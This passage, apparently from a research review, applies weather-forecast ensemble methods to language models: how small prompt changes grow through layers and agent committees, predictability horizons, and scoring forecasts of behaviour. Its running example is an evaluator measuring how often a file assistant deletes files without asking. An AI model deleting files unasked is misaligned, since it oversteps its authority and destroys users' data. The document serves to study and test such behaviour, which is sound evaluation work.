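A change can therefore affect later text only if it remains accessible to the model until a token flips. An agent whose software deletes old messages might likewise lose a difference in wording, unless that difference had already changed something the agent wrote. Jaca and colleagues did not test agents, and the exact pattern they found depended on the size of the noise.

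### Which parts of the network amplify a change

Jaca and colleagues also calculated how much each part of a layer can stretch a small change. Attention and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, can both amplify a change, since their largest possible stretching factor exceeded 1 in every layer. The feed-forward block also enlarged changes in an average direction, except in the first few layers.

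Attention computes a weighted average of earlier tokens. Averaging alone can't enlarge a change, but a small change can also shift the weights from one earlier token to another, which causes the extra amplification. The most that attention could amplify a change rose roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so a context four times as long would roughly double it.

Normalization can shrink a difference because it scales hidden states back to a standard size. If the preceding steps have doubled the size of a hidden state, normalization halves it, along with any difference it contains. It also removes the part of a difference that only makes the hidden state larger or smaller. The original difference can still remain after the block because the residual connection adds each block's input to its output.

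When all these parts worked together, a change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights.

Li and colleagues reported almost the reverse for a Qwen2 model with 14 billion weights. Its early layers mostly reduced changes, and its later layers enlarged them. They illustrated this with one short input, "Cats are animals", by altering a single number in a hidden state and measuring the effect on only the next layer. Jaca and colleagues followed changes through all the layers, which is closer to what happens when someone alters a prompt.

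Results for single layers can mislead because each layer stretches some directions more than others. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, Farid divided the logarithm of the whole stack's maximum stretching by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's maximum. The ratio fell from 0.52 before training to 0.22 afterwards. Training made the individual layers more sensitive, but the directions that consecutive layers stretched most matched less often.

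### Testing whether close choices are the weak points

If runs split where margins are small, an experimenter should be able to pick the vulnerable tokens in advance. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, did this with a committee of five Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents. The agents discussed health-care funding for 20 rounds and then chose one of three plans. With greedy decoding and no interference, every replay matched the original exactly.

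The researchers selected tokens with small and large margins, and in each trial they pushed the hidden state once in a late layer. The pushes ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the hidden state's size. A trial counted as a branch if any of the next ten tokens differed from the original. This happened in 604 of 5,120 small-margin trials (11.8%) and in none of the 2,560 large-margin trials.

Both totals include replays with no push. Among low-margin trials with a push, the rate was 13.5%. More than half of the branches came from the largest push, which was as big as the hidden state. Pushes of 10% of that size or less caused 142 branches in 3,200 trials, or 4.4%. The contrast with high-margin tokens is still convincing, because even the largest push had no effect on them. In a repeat of the test on five other policy questions, 542 of 3,640 low-margin trials branched, compared with 3 of 1,820 high-margin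 ones.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai ran a comparison on content tokens with letters or digits to test whether high-margin tokens were stable only because many were punctuation or fixed formatting. They found 136 branches in 1,260 low-margin trials and none in 1,260 high-margin trials. In 63% of the branches, the original runner-up replaced the first token that changed.

The researchers also tested whether the margin itself was responsible. At the same tokens, they pushed the hidden state either in the direction that most reduces the margin or in the opposite direction. The first push caused a branch in 43.3% of trials and the second in 2.5%. Some difference was inevitable, since they had calculated the first direction to reduce the margin. The test shows that the calculation still holds when the model generates real text.

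To test whether the branches affected decisions, the researchers let 15 of the altered low-margin discussions continue to the end. The later text differed in all 15, but only four changed a stated preference or decision, and three ended with a different final decision. The other agents could ignore a changed phrase or reach the same conclusion in a different way. Fifteen selected cases are too few to estimate how often a branch changes a decision. Because the pushes were artificial, the study also can't show how often a user's rewording would cause a branch.

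### The dispute over chaos

A system is chaotic in the strict sense only if nearby states separate exponentially on average over a long run, while the system stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle. One small difference with a large effect is therefore not enough to show chaos. Jaca and colleagues argue that their reasoning model has the hallmarks of chaos, including sensitivity to tiny changes, bounded hidden states and a fractal structure in the paths those states follow. But they concede that they can't robustly estimate the rate of exponential separation because tokens are discrete.

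Li and colleagues state outright that large language models are chaotic systems, but their evidence is weaker. Their positive exponents describe growth from one layer to the next, and their model has only 40 layers, so the growth can't be averaged over a long run. They define an exponent for text generation but don't report measuring it. They also found that setting the smallest 5% of activations (the numbers inside the network) to zero cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by over 20%. This intervention damages every layer, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that a small difference at the start would grow.

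The strongest evidence for chaos comes from a different kind of feedback. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the step that picks a token. After a fixed prompt, the model receives an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and its output then produces the next average:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_i p_i(x_t)\, e_i$$

Here $x_t$ is the current average, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $p_i(x_t)$ is that token's probability. Since $x_t$ can change by any amount, apart from rounding, the usual methods for measuring an exponent work. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Jones found positive exponents at some temperatures and settings, while at others the loop settled into repeating text. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops,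 but only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

This loop keeps the prompt and one averaged token, whereas a chatbot's context normally grows as it writes, and Jones states that ordinary sampled generation is a different system. At low temperatures, though, the loop amplifies differences most when the leading tokens are nearly tied, and such near-ties also make ordinary greedy decoding vulnerable to small input changes.

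During ordinary generation, however, small input changes appear to shrink rather than grow. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, swapped two tokens in each of 1,000 prompts and had nine small models write 1,000 tokens at various temperatures. A measure similar to the Lyapunov exponent was negative, averaging between about −0.2 and −2. In comparisons between different prompts, the distance between hidden states fell at first and then hovered around a level above zero.

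A negative value here doesn't mean the runs converged. Horváth's method subtracts a fitted amount from each distance before calculating the growth, and Horváth warns that this subtraction partly determines the result and that the measure is not a rigorous exponent. Swapping two tokens is also a large initial change, so any rapid growth could be over within the first few tokens, and the study recorded hidden states only every ten tokens.

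The table in Farid's survey lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones, but the survey's text describes the exponent for generation as unmeasured. These statements are compatible if "divergence" means only that runs separate. Jaca and colleagues observed separation but did not obtain a reliable exponent, and Jones obtained exponents for a different loop.

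Greedy decoding cannot be chaotic in the strict sense if the model sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, because there are finitely many possible contexts and the text must eventually repeat. But the number of possible contexts is so large that this matters little in practice. Lorenz reached the same conclusion about digital computers.

### What an evaluator can conclude anyway

An evaluator can use the mechanism without settling this dispute. The file-deletion test should let the assistant work for as long as it would in real use. Changed text often leads to the same outcome, so the evaluator should compare what the assistant did to the files. Comparing the text of the replies could greatly overstate how much the assistant's behaviour varies.

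Jones provides more evidence that the text can change while the final answer stays the same. Three reasoning models answered school mathematics problems twice, with only the grouping of requests on the computer changed. With ordinary sampled reasoning, between 10% and 22% of answers differed, depending on the model. All 132 differences were on problems where at least one run hit a token limit. No answers changed on the 477 problems where both runs finished within the limits. Problems that finish quickly may simply be easier, and 17% of one model's answers still changed when it had a longer limit. Even so, an evaluator should count unfinished runs separately, because the effect of a token limit could otherwise be mistaken for sensitivity to the input.

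Where token scores are available, small margins can help the evaluator choose which requests to test more. For example, if the assistant's control run has a near-tie just before it either asks permission or calls the delete tool, that request is worth testing with more formulations and repeats. The margin alone doesn't give the probability of a deletion, because tokens with equal margins can differ in how easily a change to the hidden state flips them, and a flip may have no consequences.

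The evaluator also can't use a growth rate from any of these studies to calculate how long a forecast will remain useful. The rates come from rounding-sized noise, artificial pushes or a different feedback loop, and none of them describes how an ordinary rewording affects a particular behaviour. To measure that, the evaluator has to run the ensemble and compare its members at several points along the task.

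## Measuring how far ahead behaviour can be predicted

A forecast of tomorrow's weather is much more useful than the average for the time of year, but a forecast for a single day three months from now is not. The predictability horizon lies somewhere between the two, at the lead time beyond which an ensemble adds nothing to the long-run average. We can also ask how far ahead a language model's behaviour can be predicted. An evaluator who has read an employee's request can probably predict the file assistant's first action, but perhaps not its thirtieth.

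### The limit on weather forecasts

The members of a weather ensemble start close together and drift apart. In *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that predictability ends when the members differ from each other as much as random draws from the forecast model's climate would. The spread then stays roughly level, which forecasters call saturation.

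According to ECMWF (2015), the error of a single forecast saturates 41% above the error of always forecasting the average. This is because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. A single run therefore becomes less accurate than the average some time before its error saturates. A good ensemble avoids this because its probabilities approach the long-run frequencies as its members scatter.

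In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher define the horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble stops being more skilful than the long-run distribution of weather. They estimate it at 16 to 23 days for conditions at one place and moment, and considerably longer for averages over time.

The better-known figure of two weeks refers to single forecasts. It dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, Zhang et al. (2019) put the practical limit, given today's measurements and models, at about 10 days. Cutting the error in the starting state by 90% would extend it by up to five days. They conclude that an intrinsic limit would probably remain even with a nearly perfect model and starting state.

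Sun and colleagues describe the growth of error with the equation

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (a\varepsilon + b)(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error as a fraction of its saturation level. The term $a\varepsilon$ is ordinary exponential growth, and $1-\varepsilon$ slows the growth as saturation approaches. The term $b$ stands for error that rises from very small scales, such as individual storm clouds, even if the starting error is zero. If $b$ were 0, every halving of a small starting error would buy about the same amount of extra time, without end. With $b$ above 0, even a perfect start buys only a finite amount.

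Vonich and Hakim (2025) question the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They adjusted the starting states of 732 forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, using the weather that actually followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. Forecasters can't make these adjustments in advance because they depend on later weather. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since they reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%.

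In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), the same researchers also adjusted GraphCast's weights, and kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements fell from 64% to 10%. One model's long-range skill is therefore weak evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is.

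### When low spread is a fault

A forecasting system can overestimate how far ahead behaviour can be predicted. Tobias Selz and George Craig showed this in 2023 by giving the AI weather model Pangu-Weather several almost identical starting states. The forecasts diverged very slowly, and LMU Munich's *Current AI weather models cannot simulate the butterfly effect* (2024) concludes that the model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

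Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test in 2026 to six AI models. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. In ICON, a physics-based model, the variance of the wind across members grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. When they varied the size of the starting differences, ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. (They placed the horizon where spread reached 25% of saturation, and acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.)

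Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora, had no such limit. Their errors grew at the same modest rate no matter how small they were, which would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast and some others showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise. The fast growth disappeared in two models when Selz and Craig ran them on a CPU instead of a GPU.

AI models designed to produce ensembles have a similar weakness. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four and found that they reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale spread poorly. Both teams used forecasts from a single date, 26 June 2021, so the exact figures could differ in other weather.

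However, slow error growth is only partly a defect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace it to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. Tiny errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Selz and Craig also see no sign that the missing growth harms everyday forecasts, because real measurement errors are far larger than the ones they tested.

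Ensemble members may agree because of how the test is set up rather than because the behaviour is predictable. Even when the test runs the real language model, its set-up can remove differences that real use would contain. For example, a simulated user may give the same reply every time, saved tool outputs may return the same folder listing in every run, or the rewordings may all come from one model with a narrow range of styles. Any of these would lower the spread between members and make the prediction horizon look longer than it is.

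### Finding the horizon of a language model

The following procedure carries the meteorologists' method over by analogy:

1. Fix the behaviour and the unit of lead time. For the file assistant, this could be the type of action it takes (list, read, move, delete, ask or finish) at each step.
2. Run the ensemble on many requests and save every step. Include repeats of identical input. If a run ends early, record "finished" for its remaining steps.
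3. At each step $t$, calculate $D(t)$, the share of pairs of runs on the same request that differ.
4. Calculate $S(t)$, the same share for pairs of runs on different requests chosen at random. This is the saturation level.
5. Find the step from which $D(t)$ stays as high as $S(t)$, allowing for sampling error.

The share of predictability that remains at step $t$ is

$$P(t) = 1 - \frac{D(t)}{S(t)}$$

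which is 1 when all runs on a request agree and 0 at the horizon. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Step | Differ, same request | Differ, unrelated requests | Predictability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 12% | 75% |
| 5 | 21% | 60% | 65% |
| 10 | 48% | 72% | 33% |
| 20 | 71% | 72% | 1% |

The horizon here is about 20 steps. The first row shows why the evaluator needs a saturation level for every step. Runs rarely differ at step 1, whether they are on the same request or unrelated ones, because nearly all of them start by listing a folder.

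With few requests, sampling error can hide a real gap between the curves and make the horizon look closer than it is. Resampling whole requests, not individual runs, gives a fair margin of error. The evaluator could also report where $P(t)$ falls below a level chosen in advance, much as Selz and Craig used a fixed threshold.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, a single run is a worse forecast than the long-run rate $p$ once $D$ exceeds half of $S$. If one run serves as the forecast for another, the squared error is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, so it averages $D$. Always forecasting $p$ gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is half of $S$. A large ensemble remains a better forecast than $p$ until $D$ equals $S$.

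In the file-deletion test, two runs on the same request differ in whether a deletion occurs 6.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for two runs on unrelated requests. Knowing the request therefore removes only about 11% of the uncertainty. Predicting from one test run per request would be less accurate than predicting a 4% chance of deletion for every request. The ensemble does slightly better than this flat rate because it identifies the 50 requests that have any risk of deletion.

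### Same text, same plan, same outcome

Two runs can match in their exact words, their actions or their final result, and each kind of match has its own prediction horizon. The horizon for exact words is usually very short. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, coding runs with identical setups often diverged within a few dozen tokens, even at temperature 0.

Divergence in the text may have no practical effect. One run of the file assistant might begin "Let me look at the folder" and another "I'll check what's there". Both then list the same files and ask before deleting any. The texts differ from the first token, but the plan and the outcome are the same. Similarly, ECMWF points out that weather forecasts can reach beyond two weeks if forecasters carefully choose the scale of what they predict, even though they can't predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

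An evaluator comparing plans needs to distinguish a brief detour from a lasting change. Zhang and Guo do this with "cascade depth", the number of consecutive steps after the first divergence that match no later step of the original run. The outcome may remain predictable even when the plans differ, for instance if one run sorts the files before asking and another asks first. The outcome can also be less predictable than the plan, for instance if two runs take the same 19 steps but one asks at the twentieth and the other deletes.

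### Five agents over twenty rounds

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured divergence over a long interaction. They had committees of five agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose one of three options. The policy questions came from 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's positions and up to 15 earlier arguments, then wrote a new argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

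The average of the five agents' preferences in round $t$ of run $i$ is a point $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_t^{(i)}$, made up of three shares that add up to 1. The spread of $R$ runs is the average distance between their points:

$$D(t) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left\lVert \bar{\mathbf{p}}_t^{(i)} - \bar{\mathbf{p}}_t^{(j)} \right\rVert$$

In the more controlled of their two experiments, Shimao and colleagues ran all five agents on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding on a single chip. They gave the committee 20 wordings of each scenario (the original, 10 rephrasings and 9 formatting changes) and checked by hand that the facts, options and constraints stayed the same. The committees still diverged over the rounds in almost every scenario, and often reached different decisions. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because exact reruns were identical.

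Rewording the scenarios affected the agents' decisions even when they judged each scenario once, without discussion. Discussion tended to make this effect larger, particularly in the most sensitive scenarios.

The second experiment used commercial models at temperature 0. Some committees were five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, and others mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In some committees, each agent also had a role, such as chair. Shimao and colleagues fitted an exponential growth rate $\lambda$ (a practical counterpart of the Lyapunov exponent) to the spread in rounds 3 to 20. The doubling time is $\ln 2/\lambda$.

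| Committee | Growth rate per round | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds |

These rates come from about 20 repeated runs of one unchanged health scenario for each type of committee. They measure how fast differences that arise on the companies' servers grow, so an evaluator can't use them to predict how fast runs with reworded inputs would diverge.

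Differences between runs grew more slowly in all four scenarios tested when agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of 15, and in both scenarios tested with only one argument visible. Shimao and colleagues suggest that agents who keep reacting to old arguments feed earlier differences back into the discussion. These tests also used repeated runs of unchanged prompts, so they don't show how much a shorter memory would help when prompts are reworded. An evaluator should at least give an agent the same memory in the test as in the product.

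### Why the rates don't extend beyond twenty rounds

The slowest committee's doubling time of 31 rounds is longer than the experiment. That rate implies that the spread rose by about 46% over the 17 rounds covered by the fit. Linear growth to the same endpoint would differ from exponential growth by only about 2% at the midpoint, which is too little to detect in 20 noisy runs. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the spread would have doubled by round 34 or levelled off at round 25.

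The spread also has a ceiling. Two committees that are each certain of a different option are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart. Across 20 runs, the average distance can't exceed about 0.99, a maximum reached when the runs split almost evenly between the three options. Suppose a mixed committee without roles has a spread of 0.1 at round 20. Growing at a rate of 0.0947, the spread would reach the ceiling by round 44, and by round 100 the formula would give nearly 200. The growth must slow down well before then, but finding out when requires running more rounds.

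### Interaction doesn't always amplify differences

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how agents respond when their instructions present the same character differently. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when it received its persona in a plain format, but only 23.0% of the time with a descriptive version of the same persona.

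Against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, the same change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. Playing another agent therefore amplified the effect, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it reduced the effect by 8.8 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume in advance whether testing one agent will understate or overstate the effect in a group. A shift of 75 points may also mean that the two versions didn't ask for the same conduct.

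The same team simulated a social network of 100 agents for 15 rounds and changed the personas from bullet points to prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or staying silent, in 99.7% of comparisons, but the same target in only 55.1%. To an evaluator who recorded only the type of action, their behaviour would look almost perfectly predictable. The choice of target mattered because agents with prose personas interacted more often with members of opposing groups. An evaluator testing the file assistant should likewise record which file it deletes, at least when comparing runs on the same request.

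### Long runs can come back together

A single agent can diverge as well. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) argues that small differences in what a tool returns can lead an agent to take different actions, even under greedy decoding. But longer runs don't always diverge more.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of agents interacted for 200 rounds while the researchers periodically added unrelated passages to their prompts. The passages diverted the conversations only temporarily before the agents returned to a narrow range of content. The researchers ran this test only three times, and the agents may have recovered more easily because the passages never entered their lasting memory. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive after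 some steps, even without shared memory.

Whether a run settles or drifts can depend on the task. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model repeatedly processed its own output for 50 rounds. The texts settled around a stable meaning when the instruction was to paraphrase, but kept drifting when it was to negate. An assistant that keeps tidying the same folder may behave more like the paraphrasing loop than one that keeps receiving new goals, but one model and two prompts are too little evidence to conclude that.

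Runs that agree in their later turns may be repeating the same mistake. *Pigeonholing* (2026) asked 50 difficult science questions 50 times each and found that the answers became less varied as turns accumulated. It also measured how much mistakes earlier in a conversation reduce accuracy.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, found that models' hidden states spread out more from turn to turn in successful runs than in failed ones, although the difference was not statistically significant for airline bookings. Because this spread is measured within each run rather than between rewordings, it can't be used to estimate $D(t)$.

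Because runs can reconverge, the evaluator should plot both curves to the end of the task instead of stopping where they first meet. If runs on every request eventually settle into the same behaviour, $S(t)$ will fall along with $D(t)$. An evaluator who measured saturation only at step 10 would then see low disagreement at step 100 and wrongly conclude that the request still determined what the assistant did.

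## Checking the forecast against what the model then does

Every calculation so far has used only the ensemble's own runs, which show how often the assistant deleted a file under ten formulations of each request. Nobody has yet compared the 200 forecasts with what happened afterwards, a step meteorologists call verification. Meteorologists can observe the weather that follows a forecast, but an evaluator has to decide what to count as the outcome, and some choices make the test far too easy.

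### What to count as the outcome

The check that takes the least work is to hold back some of the generated wordings. The evaluator could forecast from nine wordings of each request and compare the forecast with how the model responds to the tenth. This is an easy test to pass because the same language model wrote all ten from the same instructions. If that model never produces typos or rambling backstories, the test won't include any, and the forecast can pass but still be wrong for staff who write that way. A failure would still be informative, because a forecast that can't predict the response to the tenth wording from the other nine is unlikely to work for real users.

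Faghih and colleagues argue that real wording varies at least as much as their checked paraphrases, so models should be at least as unstable in practice. That is plausible for spread, but it doesn't make the behaviour rate a lower bound, because real wording could make a behaviour more or less common.

Verification of AI weather models has a similar weakness. Researchers often compare the forecasts with "analysis fields", which are estimates of the atmosphere's state made partly by a physics-based forecasting model. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, recommend also using actual observations, though they admit these take more expertise to interpret.

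Wordings by real users are a harder test. The company could ask twenty employees to request the same job in their own words. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer models write new replies to a sample of these conversations. Such data are better for checking the overall behaviour rate than for checking individual requests, since few people ask for the same thing in many different ways.

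The company cares about how the assistant behaves in deployment, but that behaviour can be observed only after release, and usually only by the developer or operator. Each employee's request also arrives only once. If the forecast gave a 16% chance of a deletion and the assistant deleted nothing, that single result doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate, so the evaluator has to pool many forecasts and score them together.

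### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

A reliability diagram is the simplest check. The evaluator groups the forecasts by their stated probability $p_k$ and plots the share of cases in each group where the behaviour occurred, $\bar{o}_k$, against $p_k$. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the assistant deletes files in 30% of the cases where the forecast was 16%, the point for that group lies above the diagonal because the forecasts were too low.

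The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - o_t)^2$$

Here $o_t$ is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A bad score doesn't show what is wrong with the forecasts. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

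$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts, and $\bar{o}$ is the overall rate of the behaviour. Reliability measures the distance from the diagonal, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the behaviour is common from cases where it is rare. Uncertainty depends only on the behaviour.

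Suppose half of the forecasts are 90% and come true 70% of the time, while the other half are 10% and come true 10% of the time. Overall, 40% of the forecasts come true.

| | Forecasts of 90% | Forecasts of 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap between forecast and outcome rate | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 (reliability) |
| Squared gap between outcome rate and overall rate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 (resolution) |

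Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17. These forecasts distinguish the cases well but are overconfident at the highest probabilities.

Whether 0.17 is good depends on what someone could have achieved without the ensemble. The skill score measures the improvement over a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A baseline that always forecasts the long-run rate of 40% would score 0.24, so the skill here is 29%. A skill of 0 means the ensemble was no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it was worse.

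A good forecast can have a low skill score. Even if the measured rates in the file-deletion test were exactly right, the skill score would be only 12.5%, because a forecast for a whole request can't predict chance variation or the wording an employee picks.

For a quantity such as the number of files deleted, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

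$F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no greater than $x$, $y$ is the outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 when $x \ge y$ and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold (more than zero files, more than one file, and so on).

### Why small ensembles look overconfident

Suppose the true behaviour rates of many requests are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and an evaluator runs each request five times. When all five runs show the behaviour, the ensemble's forecast is 100%, but the behaviour will occur in only about 86% of later runs, because some requests with lower rates show it five times by chance. When 50 independent runs all show the behaviour, the figure is 98%. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) note in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* that this effect tilts the reliability diagram towards overconfidence even when the ensemble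 members and the real outcome come from the same distribution.

"Fair" scores remove the penalty that comes purely from ensemble size. For $n$ independent runs with a measured rate of $\hat{p}$, the fair Brier score of one forecast is

$$(\hat{p}-o)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

Bröcker and colleagues suggest using such scores to compare systems with ensembles of different sizes. The correction matters most when the ensemble is very small. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) train a weather model with the fair CRPS using only two members at a time.

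The file-deletion test needs a different correction because its 50 runs share ten formulations. The evaluator should subtract one tenth of the variance among the ten formulation rates. For one of the troublesome requests, this comes to 0.011, four times what the formula for independent runs would give. An evaluator who used that formula would count some of the sampling error from drawing only ten formulations as forecast error.

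The fair score is used to compare methods because it estimates how well each would do with an unlimited ensemble. The ordinary score measures how well the 50-run forecast does, which is what matters to a company that has to act on that forecast.

### Comparing spread with error

If an ensemble is reliable, the outcome behaves like one more member. The error of the ensemble average then has two sources: the outcome's own variation and the sampling error of the average, which is $1/n$ as large in variance. On average, therefore,

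$$\overline{(\bar{x}-y)^2} = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\overline{S^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the ensemble average, $y$ the outcome and $S^2$ the variance among members. The spread-skill ratio is the square root of the right side divided by the left. A value below 1 suggests an underdispersed ensemble. In the example with forecasts of 90% and 10%, a large ensemble has a variance of 0.09 and a mean squared error of 0.17, so the ratio is 0.73.

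A constant bias also pushes the ratio of spread to error below 1, because it adds to the error without changing the spread. The evaluator should therefore compare the average forecast with the average outcome before interpreting the ratio. A ratio of 1 doesn't establish a spread-skill relationship. An ensemble with the same spread on every request could have a ratio of 1, but its spread wouldn't show which forecasts to distrust. To test for the relationship, the evaluator groups the forecasts by spread and calculates the error in each group.

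A rank histogram gives more detail. The evaluator sorts each forecast's members from lowest to highest and counts how often the outcome falls in each position among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, and if the ensemble is reliable, the outcome falls in each equally often. A U shape means the outcome falls outside the members' range too often (underdispersion), a hump means it falls in the middle too often, and a slope means bias.

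A rank histogram works for continuous scores but not for single yes-or-no outcomes, because nearly all the values tie. Forecasters break ties at random, as Kocsis and Baran (2026) do in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. If a request leads to no deletions in 50 runs and none in the real use that follows, all 51 values are 0 and the outcome's rank is random. Three quarters of the file-deletion requests could produce a flat histogram this way, whatever the quality of the forecasts.

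The evaluator can get around this by running the model on a new wording, as many times as on each of the old ones, and ranking the new deletion rate among the ten existing rates. Ties at 0 would still be common for the safe requests, so the histogram is worth drawing only for the others.

### How an unreliable ensemble can pass

Dirkson and Buehner argue that weather centres rely too heavily on spread-skill comparisons and rank histograms. An ensemble can pass both when its faults cancel. They show that the expected difference between the two sides of the spread-error equation is

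$$\Delta\sigma^2 - 2\,\Delta\Sigma - (\Delta\mu)^2$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the bias in the average, and $\Delta\sigma^2$ is a member's variance across all forecasts minus the truth's. $\Delta\Sigma$ is how much more closely the members vary with each other than with the truth. All three are 0 for a reliable ensemble, but the sum can also be 0 when the individual terms are not.

In one simulation of 100,000 forecasts, each member varied over time with four times the variance of the truth. That made $\Delta\sigma^2$ equal to 3 and $\Delta\Sigma$ equal to 1.5, which cancel exactly. When the ensemble predicted something extreme, the truth was usually milder. The spread still matched the error and the rank histogram was flat, but the reliability diagram showed that the forecasts greatly exaggerated the chance of extreme events.

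A hypothetical yes-or-no case is even worse. Suppose a large ensemble forecasts a 10% chance for half the requests and 30% for the other half, but the event happens 20% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second. The ensemble rates the safer requests as riskier. Its average variance and mean squared error are both 0.15, so its spread-skill ratio is a perfect 1. Always forecasting the long-run rate of 15% would give a mean squared error of 0.1275, so the ensemble's skill relative to that baseline is −18%.

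Adding stranger and stranger rewordings until the ratio reaches 1 would therefore be a mistake. Dirkson and Buehner warn that this kind of tuning can make weather forecasts worse while the diagnostics improve. The reliability diagram and the skill score are safer checks for a yes-or-no behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour and predicting correctness

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia under all 50 versions of the question, an evaluator can be almost certain that it will name Sydney again, but would be wrong to take the agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Much of the research on spread in language models concerns correctness and is easily misread as evidence about behaviour.

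The results from Faghih and colleagues include a rough test of predicting behaviour. Their paraphrase generator did not write the original benchmark questions, so each original can stand in for a new wording from a different source. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the most common verdict across wordings (correct or incorrect) differed from the verdict on GPT-4.1's answer to the original in 3.1% of cases. Always predicting "correct" would have been wrong in 6% of cases. On SimpleQA, the mismatch was 13.9%, whereas always predicting "incorrect", the most common verdict there, would have been wrong about half the time. These figures slightly overstate the ensemble's accuracy because the original wording was counted in the majority. They also test only the majority verdict, not whether a larger spread meant a less certain prediction.

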